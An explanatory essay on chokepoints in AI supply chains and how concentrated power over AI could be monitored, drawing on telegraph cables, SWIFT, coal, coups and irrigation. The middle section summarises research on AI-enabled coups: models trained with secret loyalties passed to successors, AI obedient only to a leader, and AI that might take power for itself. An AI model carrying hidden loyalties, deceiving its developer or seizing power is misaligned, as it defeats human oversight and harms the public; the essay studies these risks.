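# Chokepoints in AI supply chains and the monitoring of concentrated power

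## What a chokepoint is and what concentrated power means

The supply chain for artificial intelligence (AI) includes making chips, housing and powering them, gathering data, training models and bringing them to users. At several of these steps, a handful of firms or governments decide who gets served. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few actors control and that users cannot get around in the time that matters. Governments already use chokepoints to keep advanced chips from rival states. People who worry that AI will help a small group gain power over everyone else are also interested in chokepoints, because outsiders could use them to see who is building up AI capacity and perhaps stop them.

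Concentrated power is the ability of a person, firm or state to impose its will on many others without effective checks. The idea of power as the ability to impose one's will goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, on whom Stead and Hobbs also draw in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A huge company is powerful, but its power is not concentrated in this sense if courts, competitors and its own staff can still stop it. Stead and Hobbs reserve "extreme" for a further stage, in which a small group has severely disempowered a majority of people and nobody can contest or reverse the arrangement.

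### From a lithography machine to an app

A chatbot's answer depends on a supply chain that starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that produce it. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make processors that other companies design, above all Nvidia in the United States. These processors would sit idle much of the time without memory that delivers data fast enough, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Joining the processor and memory into one working AI chip is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of that too.

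The chips then go into data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of these data centres and rent out computing power, or compute, to others. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses it for a training run, in which thousands of chips process a body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The trained weights are stored as a file, which a thief can copy over a network, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Finally, the developer puts the model into an app or sells other businesses access through a programming interface (an API).

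| Step | Main actors | What they could refuse | What they could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | New machines, spare parts, repairs | Which factories can make advanced chips |
| Processor | Nvidia, TSMC | Chips; production capacity | Orders from direct customers, less often the final user |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Supply to a chip designer | How many AI chips a designer plans to build |
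| Packaging | TSMC | A place in the production queue | How many finished AI chips leave the line |
| Data centre | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Rental, including to a customer in mid-run | Who rents, how many chips and for how long |
| Training run | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Access for their own staff | What a model can do before outsiders know it exists |
| Model weights | The same developers | Copies, until they publish the file | Use on their own systems; almost nothing after publication |
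| App | Developers; Apple and Google as owners of app stores | Accounts; a listing in the store | Questions and answers; downloads |

States partly control most of the chokepoints in the table. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its best machines, and the US government decides whether Nvidia may export its best chips, so when a company refuses to sell, it is often because a state has forbidden the sale.

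Not every row is a chokepoint. Someone who loses access to one chatbot can open another within minutes, while a chipmaker that loses ASML would wait years for an equivalent supplier, if one ever appeared. Market shares give a first hint (Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia at 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026), but they don't measure how long a customer would need to find a substitute.

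### Refusing and watching

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, distinguish the power to observe others from the power to shut them out. They think global trade and finance became concentrated in a few hubs and left states unequally dependent on one another, whereas earlier liberal writers on globalisation had expected connections to spread widely and dependence to be more or less equal. A payment service, for example, becomes more useful with each new user, so newcomers join the one that already has the most, and eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Companies built the hubs for efficiency and market power, but a state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one watcher can see everybody. Such a state can also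 deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. "Denial" is a plainer term, and it distinguishes the act from the place where it happens.

SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, has been used both for surveillance and to deny access. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying it was a carrier, much like a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, and SWIFT, which kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia, complied. For years afterwards the Treasury secretly searched those records for evidence of terrorist financing. In March 2012 the European Union, under American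 pressure, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. This cut off Iran's major financial institutions, including its central bank, from the international payment system, and regaining access became one of Iran's chief demands in the nuclear negotiations.

Whether a government with authority over a hub can use either power depends on its statutes and agencies, and on what its domestic opponents will put up with. The table above is therefore a list of possibilities. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through companies and cables in the United States, and after 2001 American intelligence agencies collected data from it on an enormous scale. But the US government seldom tried to cut anyone off, because it lacked the legal means to make internet companies do so and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

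Monitoring can also stay effective for longer than denying access, because people under observation may not find out for years, while a bank or chipmaker that loses its supplier knows at once and starts looking for another. Farrell and Newman cite the US decision to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, which appears to have pushed Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips altogether.

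Their article is about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, broadens the definition to cover any actor that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This suits AI better because a cloud provider could use its position against a customer, or a chief executive against a government.

### States, firms and people

Power over AI can concentrate in a few states, a few firms, or a few people inside one organisation, and someone who checks for only one of these can miss the others.

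*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure from another source that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A competition authority would find few major suppliers in this market but still some competition, since a customer who dislikes one can switch to either of the other two. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta would notice that all three companies are American, so a single state has jurisdiction over nearly nine-tenths of the supply. Power may also be concentrated within any one of the companies. If only a few dozen people can use its newest model before release, and they all answer to one executive, competition from the other two companies does little to check what that executive does with the model in the meantime.

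SWIFT had the reverse pattern. Measured by firm, its market was about as concentrated as a market can be, as the European Commission noted in 1997. But SWIFT was subject to both European and American law, so in 2012 neither side could easily have used it against Iran alone. This gave little protection in 2018, when the United States threatened to reimpose the ban and SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections.

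### Why control of AI might become political power

Owning scarce chips makes a company rich, but it takes a further argument to show that it could also give the company political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make that argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They begin with the observation that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decrees and workers to turn up, and that any of these people can refuse.

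In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers fall in line and the coup succeeds. A tenth of the army can do this even when the majority would have preferred the old government. But the plotters still need everyone else afterwards. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back because it met so much discontent across society.

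AI could remove that need. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Employers that large have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable. A leader with enough capable AI systems could get the work done without persuading anyone. Governments would also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens if most tax revenue came from AI companies instead of from people's work. The need for people has already fallen on a small scale in surveillance, where AI has sharply cut the labour needed to watch a whole population, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026).

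Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider much stronger systems. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. These capabilities were far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They describe three ways such systems could lead to a coup.

One is AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders, which can happen openly. In one scenario, a head of state insists during a crisis with a rival power that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

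Another route to concentrated power is through secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve the public but secretly works for someone else. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy a system that has it.

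The remaining route is exclusive access. Forethought's researchers expect the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise or as a government merges the companies for security, and they think the first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead. The strongest models are dangerous, which is a good reason to let few people inside that developer use them, but executives can exempt themselves from the restriction. Automation also removes the researchers who would have worked with a new model and noticed what it could do.

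Supply chains matter mainly for exclusive access, because running millions of copies of a model requires data centres. They matter much less for loyalty, because whom a model obeys depends on how its developer trained it, and records of chip orders don't show that.

### Doubts and replies

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people's AI would not stop the plotters. Davidson replied that when the plotters have exclusive access, nobody else has AI as good. With loyal systems, the advantage goes to whoever sets their behaviour, since a citizen may own an excellent model and still be unable to install it on the army's robots. His reply on exclusive access holds only if a wide gap in capability opens up, which can at least be measured, and the original report acknowledges that a small group would struggle if everyone had similar systems. 80,000 Hours lists reasons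 why the gap might never open. Competition could keep good models in consumers' hands, automated research might stall, or development costs could shift in a way that lets more firms enter.

Armies are cautious about giving weapons to untested machines, but Forethought argues that fear of falling behind a rival could rush them. A coup also wouldn't require automating the whole force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out of it. Davidson suggests that, similarly, secret loyalties in 10% of AI systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

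He concedes more about detection. A company that plants a secret loyalty leaves behind training records and stored weights, and someone with a better test might expose it five years later. Military equipment also runs on hundreds of different specialised systems, and keeping hidden control over all of them may be impossible. *AI Integrity* (2026) likewise places sophisticated secret loyalties among the harder attacks to carry out. A president who claims a legal right to obedient robots avoids these problems because he has nothing to hide. On the present arguments, claiming control openly looks more plausible than securing it through secret loyalties.

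Filan suggested another reason for comfort, which is that a company that has taught a model to conceal its loyalties should fear that the model is deceiving the company too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could hold back tests that it never trained the model to pass. He did grant that this fear might slow the military's adoption of AI, which a corporate coup would depend on. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because rulers cannot reliably control it and it leaves them with large numbers of redundant, disaffected citizens. The control problem is compatible with the threat of a coup, since the Forethought report allows that a coup with disobedient AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. The two sides also disagree about whether people without work become dangerous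 to a ruler or merely lose their bargaining power, and neither has much evidence.

The most general objection, made in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. One also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The objection is fair, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer it for one means of correction, the refusal of soldiers and officials to cooperate. Separate arguments are needed for courts, legislatures, rival firms and foreign governments. The objection does not favour spreading AI as widely as possible, because dangerous capabilities are hard to monitor when they are widely held.

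### Limiting power and seizing it

Suppose a government accepts that the threat is real and sets up an office to deal with it. The office would want to know who holds large numbers of AI chips and to have the authority to cut off a dangerous buyer. It could use the same records and authority to cut off a company that had offended the ruling party, or to favour one developer until no competitor remained. Forethought lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors as one way a leading developer could prolong its lead, and advises against a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. 80,000 Hours warns that leaders may remove safeguards that get in their way, which they could do while keeping the office.

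Banks created SWIFT to avoid depending on one powerful firm. In the early 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors in America and Europe worried that they would have to rely on it. A group of them built a cooperative instead and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. Because nearly every major bank in the world eventually joined, the United States and the European Union could use SWIFT to shut Iran out.

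## What earlier control of communications and transport shows

A century before Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, Britain cut most of Germany's telegraph links with the outside world and read much of the traffic that still got through. Others have gained power by controlling telegrams, coal, oil, radio stations and irrigation water. Comparing these cases helps explain why some of them kept that power for decades, while the officers who seized Turkish state television in 2016 had lost by the next morning.

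### Britain's telegraph cables

Until 1907 every telegram between continents went through a copper cable on the seabed. In *Radio Versus Cable*, a chapter that draws on his book *The Invisible Weapon*, Headrick reports that British firms owned 56.2% of the world's submarine cable network in 1908, American firms 19.5% and French firms 9.4%. British control was weaker than these shares suggest on the North Atlantic, where the busiest cables belonged to two American companies, but stronger almost everywhere else, because many foreign cables came ashore in Britain or its colonies. The dominant British firms also controlled the Danish company that ran the land lines across Russia to China, and the American company that ran the cable across the Pacific. In *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, Headrick and Griset (2001) similarly find that competition grew on the North Atlantic after the 1880s, while Britain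 remained dominant elsewhere until the 1920s.

The All-Red Line, the British Empire's own system of telegraph cables, opened in October 1902 and took its name from the colour of British territory on maps. Its planners tried to bring every cable ashore on British soil. The wider network also had so many spare routes that a message could usually get through even after a cable was cut, according to the Museum of the History of Science.

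Britain first used its position in the telegraph cable network to inspect, censor and block foreign telegrams during the Anglo-Boer War of 1899–1902. France and Germany responded by trying to build rival networks. Headrick calls the attempt hopeless, since cables were too expensive and British ships could cut them as soon as a war began.

By 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence had approved a plan to do that to Germany, according to Boyd's *The security of subsea cables*. On 5 August 1914, a few hours after Britain declared war, a Post Office ship called the *Alert* left Dover. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* puts its departure at 01:52 and its arrival at the first target at 03:15, when the crew began dragging a hook along the seabed. Most of them had not known the purpose of the voyage when they sailed. Within hours they had cut the cables that ran from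 the German port of Emden down the Channel to France, Spain, Africa and the Americas. Separate operations cut Germany's lines to Britain and more distant links such as the one between Liberia and Brazil.

Britain had already sent censors to its cable stations. The 180 in Britain handled 50,000 messages a day, roughly 280 each, and another 400 worked at 120 stations overseas. Because Britain had cut the cables it couldn't read, Germany now had to send its telegrams over neutral countries' cables. Where these crossed British-controlled territory, Britain could demand copies of everything, so denying Germany the other cables had given Britain a way to monitor its messages.

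The most famous message it obtained this way was the Zimmermann telegram of January 1917, in which Germany's foreign minister offered Mexico American territory in return for an alliance. Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking section, deciphered it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, to use the telegram, Captain Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, had to persuade the Americans that it was genuine without revealing to Germany that Britain had broken its codes, or to the Americans that Britain was monitoring their diplomatic cable.

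British agents therefore bribed an employee of a telegraph company in Mexico to give them another copy, which the German embassy in Washington had sent on in an older code that Britain was willing to sacrifice. The Americans then got the embassy's coded original from Western Union's Washington office, and an American official in London deciphered it with keys from Room 40. The US Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram* explains that President Wilson could then say truthfully that his own people had obtained and deciphered the message. The United States declared war just over a month later, though German submarine attacks had also pushed it toward war. A British government history, *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), observes that the war's codebreakers generally put protecting their sources ahead of using what they learned.

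Radio ended Britain's dominance. Early long-distance stations were enormous, and a transatlantic pair cost up to $4 million, compared with $7 million for a cable. But a country could build stations without laying cable across seas that Britain controlled. France, which owned few cables, invested heavily in radio to bypass the British network. By 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of long-distance transmitters and France had 3,150, while the whole British Empire had 700, barely more than defeated Germany.

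Guglielmo Marconi tested shortwave radio across the world in 1924. A transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station of the same reach. Within six months of opening, the British Post Office's own shortwave service took 65% of the cable traffic to India and Australia. The main British cable company announced that it would shut down, and the government merged it with the radio companies so that radio could pay for the cables. Because anyone with a receiver could listen to radio, Britain kept its cables, including some that hardly anyone used, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year. As a result, its cable messages stayed secret in the Second World War, while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio messages. Britain could no longer isolate an enemy by cutting its cables, but it could still force the enemy to use radio, which Britain was intercepting. Near the end of the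 war, a British midget submarine cut Japan's cable from Saigon to Singapore and Hong Kong for this purpose.

### Western Union and the election of 1876

A private company can read messages too. In 1876, Western Union dominated the American telegraph, and its partner, the Associated Press (AP), used Western Union's wires to supply newspapers with much of their news. Tim Wu argues in *The Master Switch* (excerpt reposted by the blog Dialogic, 2013) that both companies wanted the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes to become president. William Henry Smith, a former politician and the AP's main political operator, was a close friend of Hayes.

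Western Union kept a copy of every telegram in its files. Outsiders had to tap a wire to read other people's telegrams, and in 1864 a stockbroker became the first American convicted of doing so. History News Network points out that someone with a friend at Western Union only needed the files. According to its account, Western Union and the *New York Times* both favoured Rutherford Hayes in the 1876 presidential election, and the company leaked a telegram to the newspaper to stop him from conceding when early results pointed to a victory for his Democratic opponent, Samuel Tilden.

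HarpWeek gives a different account, in which the Democrats revealed their doubts themselves, without any leak. On election night two Democratic chairmen asked the *Times* how many electoral votes it gave Tilden, and the editor John Reid concluded that the Democrats weren't sure they had won. The paper's early edition called the result uncertain, and at six in the morning Reid hurried to Republican headquarters to urge the party's leaders to fight on.

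Later events had less to do with telegraphy. In the disputed Southern states, boards of officials could throw out a county's votes for fraud or violence, and men with bags of money travelled south to influence them. The boards disqualified enough counties to give Hayes every disputed state, including Florida by 45 votes. He became president although Tilden had won about 51% of the popular vote. A few years later, according to American Heritage, someone leaked telegrams from Western Union's files showing that the Democrats had also tried to bribe the boards. Western Union and the AP may well have helped Hayes, but the surviving accounts don't support the claim that they made him president.

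American law later treated telegraph companies as common carriers, businesses that must serve all customers on reasonable terms and without unfair discrimination. English courts had long imposed such duties on innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods, partly because a traveller who reached a river or an inn at nightfall had nowhere else to go. The US Supreme Court drew on this tradition in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), when it let Illinois cap what Chicago's grain warehouses charged. Nine firms controlled these warehouses, which much of the Midwest's grain had to pass through.

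The Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required the operator of the first transcontinental telegraph line to send messages impartially and in the order they arrived, with priority for the government. In 1887, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate interstate railways. Congress extended the commission's authority to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910 and transferred that authority to the new Federal Communications Commission in 1934.

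Western Union allegedly read Democratic telegrams and passed them to Tilden's opponents. A duty to carry everyone's messages would not have helped him much, because nobody accuses the company of refusing to send them. Preventing such leaks requires a duty of confidentiality, which the Communications Act of 1934 included. Common-carrier duties also did little to stop AP members from keeping competing newspapers out of the association. In 1945, the Supreme Court used antitrust law to strike down the rules that let them do so.

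### Coal and oil

Workers, as well as governments and companies, can hold a chokepoint. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, argues that coal gave them this power in the late nineteenth century. Coal came from a handful of regions and travelled along a few railways and canals to the factories, ships and power stations that burned it. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore stop a country's energy supply. Nobody had been able to do that when energy came from scattered woods, pastures and rivers.

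Miners were also well placed to organise. They worked in pairs in separate underground chambers, largely out of their managers' sight, and decided for themselves where to dig. Between 1881 and 1905 American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry. In Germany, two waves of coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard line on labour and calling an international conference on working conditions. On the day it opened in 1890, some 260,000 miners in England and Wales went on strike.

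After the massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines, hired Mackenzie King, a future Canadian prime minister, to find a new way of managing workers. King warned that shutting the mines and railways could paralyse a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. In Mitchell's view, fear of such stoppages helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state, which they hoped would make workers less militant.

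Oil weakened this leverage. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, so producing it takes fewer workers, and they work above ground under supervision. Pipelines and pumps replace railwaymen, and tankers need no one to shovel fuel. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree, with branches at each end and a single trunk that strikers could block. Oil moved through a network more like an electrical grid. If a strike closed one field, a company could redirect tankers from another, and many tankers left port without a fixed destination. Mitchell adds that after the Second World War, American planners directed steel and Marshall Plan money to Middle Eastern oil partly to undermine Europe's coal miners.

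Oil workers still found weak points. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut the K3 pumping station, where the pipelines to Haifa and Tripoli divided. K3 also supplied the other stations with petrol, and the union posted guards to keep any from leaving. After two weeks the company surrounded the site with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, and the police trapped them at Fallujah. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco, the American-owned oil company, gave the names of strike leaders to the government, which imprisoned or deported them after a general strike in 1956. Force clearly contributed to these defeats, along with the physical properties of oil.

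Historians have reason to doubt parts of the argument about coal. Recent studies of mining communities emphasise how varied they were and how complicated their dealings with employers and governments could be. Mitchell himself cites these studies against an older picture of miners as an isolated and rebellious mass. The timing is also a problem for the argument, because France gave all men the vote in 1848 and Germany did so for its national parliament in 1871, before the great coal strikes, and Germany lost its democracy in 1933 while its coal mines were still running. Britain's General Strike of 1926 collapsed after nine days, and the miners eventually went back to longer hours. A post-war coal shortage and the low price of Middle Eastern oil would explain much of Europe's move to oil without any plan to weaken the miners.

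Mitchell does say that fuel alone doesn't determine politics and that strikes often failed. These objections leave intact the more modest claim that miners had unusual bargaining power and sometimes used it to win concessions. It is far less certain how much of European democracy came from that power.

### Broadcasting stations in coups

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, the source of Davidson's account of coups, treats a coup as a coordination problem among soldiers. Backing the losing side can be fatal, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes, so each officer tries to guess what the others will do. A broadcast helps them coordinate because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Calling each officer privately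 wouldn't have the same effect, because each would still wonder what the others had been told.

Singh's evidence includes detailed histories of about eight coup attempts in Ghana and of the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, and a statistical comparison across countries. The reviewer for Australian Outlook found the histories persuasive but the comparison less so, because it relies on just two factors, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Generals might succeed because they are good at convincing others they will win, or simply because they command more troops.

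Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, also models coups as coordination among elites, and claims that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, which is hard to explain by troops alone. But Capozza notes that plotters choose when to act. They move once their chances seem good enough to risk execution, so the share of coups that succeed, close to half, reflects plotters' appetite for risk more than any quality of the governments they attack. Similarly, plotters who manage to capture a radio station may already have been doing better than those who don't.

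In Turkey, on the night of 15 July 2016, rebel soldiers seized the state broadcaster and had a presenter announce that they had taken power. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that such claims are usually premature. When the government was the only broadcaster, capturing its main station was enough to silence it. But in 2016 the plotters left CNN Türk, a private news channel, on the air, and President Erdoğan used it to call his supporters into the streets. They closed it only after people had heard him. Much of the military high command had also refused to join the coup, so the plotters might have lost even if they had closed every channel.

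The Soviet plotters of 1991 controlled national television, but its staff did not fully obey them. The plotters gave a nervous press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank.

### Irrigation and despotism

Crops in a dry country die within weeks without water, so water looks like an ideal chokepoint there. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel argued that it had been one for thousands of years. Hunt and Hunt break his theory into steps in *Canal Irrigation and Local Social Organization* (1976). In his account, an arid region has a large river that could irrigate a great deal of land. Before industrialisation, only massive, centrally directed labour could build and maintain the irrigation works. Organising that labour required a state run by managers, and control of the works made the ruler a despot.

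Hunt and Hunt compared irrigation in places as different as Tanzania, Iraq, medieval Valencia and Mexico. In each place, a local body, usually of no more than a few hundred people, maintained the canals, divided the water and settled minor disputes. Higher authorities mattered more for rare tasks such as building a new system or resolving a major conflict. Local control did not always divide the water fairly. In San Juan, Mexico, the law required everyone to take the same proportional cut in a shortage, but the centre of the system, where more powerful people owned land, got more than its share.

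Hunt and Hunt think such cases don't refute Wittfogel, though many writers have treated them as if they did. He was writing about whole societies in arid regions with enormous waterworks, including flood defences and transport canals, while most anthropologists studied small communities that met few of these conditions. Their work shows that farmers can run an irrigation system without a despot, but it can't establish whether the pharaohs drew power from the Nile.

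Bali is the most famous example of local management. Its farmers belong to irrigation associations called subaks, which typically have 50 to 400 members, often from several villages. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* describes how subaks that share a weir or a stretch of river coordinate planting and water through a hierarchy of temples. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing argued that farmers ran the system democratically, without any involvement from rulers. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, disputes this and accuses him of imposing his theory on the colonial records. Bali is therefore weaker evidence against Wittfogel than many people assume, although even Lansing's critics leave a large role for the farmers. In the early 1970s, the Green Revolution brought continuous cropping that ignored the temples' schedules.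 Lansing considered the results disastrous, according to the summary of his account in *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*.

The best evidence for Wittfogel's view is statistical. In *Irrigation and Autocracy*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012) tested whether countries with a history of irrigation are more autocratic today. They didn't compare countries by their existing canals, because autocrats may simply be better at getting canals built. They used soil and climate data to estimate how much irrigation could increase the yield of each patch of land. Countries where irrigation could help most were more autocratic, and premodern societies in such places were more likely to have an elite whose power rested on natural resources.

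Irrigation may help an elite hold power in two ways. The elite can control a whole canal system by guarding the stretch near the source, but it can't control rainfall. Irrigation also makes harvests predictable. Egyptian officials could estimate yields from the height of the annual flood and set taxes in advance, so landlords couldn't easily hide part of the crop.

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender accept that states appeared centuries or even millennia before large-scale irrigation, so Wittfogel cannot be right that irrigation created them. The historian J. G. Manning, quoted by Blattman, goes further, denying any causal link between irrigation and authoritarian rule in Egypt. Local people ran much of Egypt's irrigation. Bentzen and colleagues reply that a ruler who could predict the harvest could safely leave local landlords in charge. That may be true, but if both central and local control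 count as evidence for the theory, case studies can hardly test it. The statistics support the looser claim that irrigation tended to help people who already held land or office keep it.

### When control lasts

Britain's power over cables lasted as long as other countries had no substitute for them. In an essay comparing the cable network with AI, Reddy also identifies substitution as the main limit on that power. A substitute can still be too slow or too insecure to help. Germany began building a powerful radio station near Berlin in 1906, but anyone could intercept its transmissions.

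How long a monopoly has to last depends on its purpose. Plotters may need control for only one night, while miners had to hold out until employers ran short of coal. British miners did so in the winter of 1973–74, when an oil crisis had made oil, the obvious substitute, scarce and expensive. The government called an election over the dispute and lost. Ten years later, another government built up large stocks of coal before a strike, kept the power stations running for a year and won. Irrigation is different because farmers in many dry places shared control of water, even though they had no substitute for it. The lack of a substitute therefore makes control valuable but doesn't determine who holds it.

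Needing few people to exercise control is a more reliable advantage. Fewer than 600 censors watched Britain's telegraph traffic at home and abroad, and one cooperative clerk could have opened Western Union's files. A coalfield strike needed tens of thousands of miners, any of whom might go back to work. This made the miners' power hard to sustain, but also hard for one person to take over, and the votes and pensions they won remained after their leverage declined. Control by a few people is still not enough if others can get around it, as the soldiers in the Turkish studio found.

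Secrecy matters much more for watching people than for cutting them off. If Germany had learned in time that Britain was reading its codes, it would have changed them. Plotters need secrecy only until they act, and then they want everyone to know. Workers strike openly because a secret strike would put no pressure on their employer. People who have no alternative may keep using a channel even when they know that someone is watching. Britain openly demanded copies of cable traffic during the First World War, and Germany kept sending telegrams because it believed its codes would protect them.

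Retaliation restrained the holder of a chokepoint only when the other side could do real harm without hurting itself as badly. Germany cut Russia's cables in the Baltic and the Black Sea, and Britain laid new ones around northern Norway. From 1915 Germany attacked cables in the North Sea, where Britain had enough naval control to repair them. Germany spared the Allied transatlantic cables for most of the war because it needed them too. After the United States joined the Allies, Germany tried to cut them all, but its submarines failed to do so all at once.

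In Bali, the subaks nearest the source control how much water reaches those downstream, but they also need those neighbours to flood their fields at the same time as they do, because pests starve only when a wide area is under water. *Questionnaire data analysis using information geometry* notes that flooding a wide area takes a lot of water, which can run short in the dry season. Upstream farmers presumably have the strongest reason to keep water for themselves at that time.

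## How AI supply chains differ from earlier logistics

Britain's telegraph cables lasted for decades, and a rival who wanted the same power had to lay its own. By contrast, a company that bought the world's largest collection of AI chips would soon fall behind if it stopped buying more. AI supply chains also differ from older ones in what makes them concentrated, whether people can copy their products or use them remotely, and how many workers they need. Some of these differences help outsiders see who is gaining power over AI, while others make records that once settled the question much less informative.

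| | Telegraph cables | Coal | Oil | Container shipping | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of concentration | Capital, cable ships, landing sites | Geology, a few railways | Geology, pipelines, straits | Large ports, straits | Know-how and factories |
| Life of existing holdings | Decades | Until burned | Until burned | Decades for ships and ports | Years, but their share of the world total more than halves each year |
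| Copying | Messages only | No | No | No | Model weights, at almost no cost |
| Use from a distance | Yes, through a telegraph station | No | No | No | Yes, over the internet |
| People needed | A few hundred to censor the traffic | Tens of thousands | Far fewer than coal | Far fewer dockers than loose cargo | Many to make chips, few to run them |

### Factories instead of oilfields

Which countries have oil depends on geology, while computing power depends on who has built the chip factories. *The Compute Bloc*, an opinion essay by Gretzinger, argues that this makes control of compute more durable than control of oil. Prospectors can find a new oilfield, but a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and requires knowledge that only a handful of organisations have. Gretzinger thinks a country starting from nothing would need about a decade to build one.

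A decade is a long wait for a government that needs chips now, but the chokepoint is still temporary. A large enough subsidy might eventually give Switzerland a chip industry, whereas no subsidy could give it oil deposits. As Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a factory with one of ASML's lithography machines still needs etching, cleaning and inspection equipment from other firms, along with spare parts and engineers to keep adjusting the process. A rival has to buy or imitate all of this, which takes years and requires orders and construction that outsiders would notice before the industry was running.

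The length of the chain also makes monitoring harder. Chipmaking can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Marciniak notes that a cheap chemical can stop production if it has to be extremely pure and customers need a long time to approve a replacement. An analyst who ranks suppliers by revenue would probably overlook such a chemical. Some of these inputs, such as helium, also depend on geology.

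### A stock that is soon outgrown

If the computing power of all the world's AI chips triples every year, a holder with 9% of the total who keeps every chip but can't buy more will have 3% after one year and 1% after two. In general, the share after *t* years is the original share divided by *g* to the power *t*, where *g* is the yearly growth factor.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the stock of computing power tripled in 2025. More recent figures are a little lower. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reported that the computing power sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The calculation needs the growth rate of the stock, which can be derived from the growth in sales. If the stock was 1 at the end of 2024 and 3 at the end of 2025, buyers added 2 during 2025. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, they add 5 in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027, which brings the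 stock to 8 and then 20.5. The stock therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also gives 2.6 for the annual growth of compute capacity.

If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year, the cut-off holder keeps 38% of its former share after one year and 15% after two, so its 9% share shrinks to 3.5% and then 1.3%. The decline is steeper relative to anything that grows faster than the world total.

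| Compared with | Yearly growth | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, at the 2025 rate | 3 | 33% | 11% |
| World AI compute, at the latest rate | 2.6 | 38% | 15% |
| OpenAI's compute, at its 2024–25 rate | 4 | 25% | 6% |
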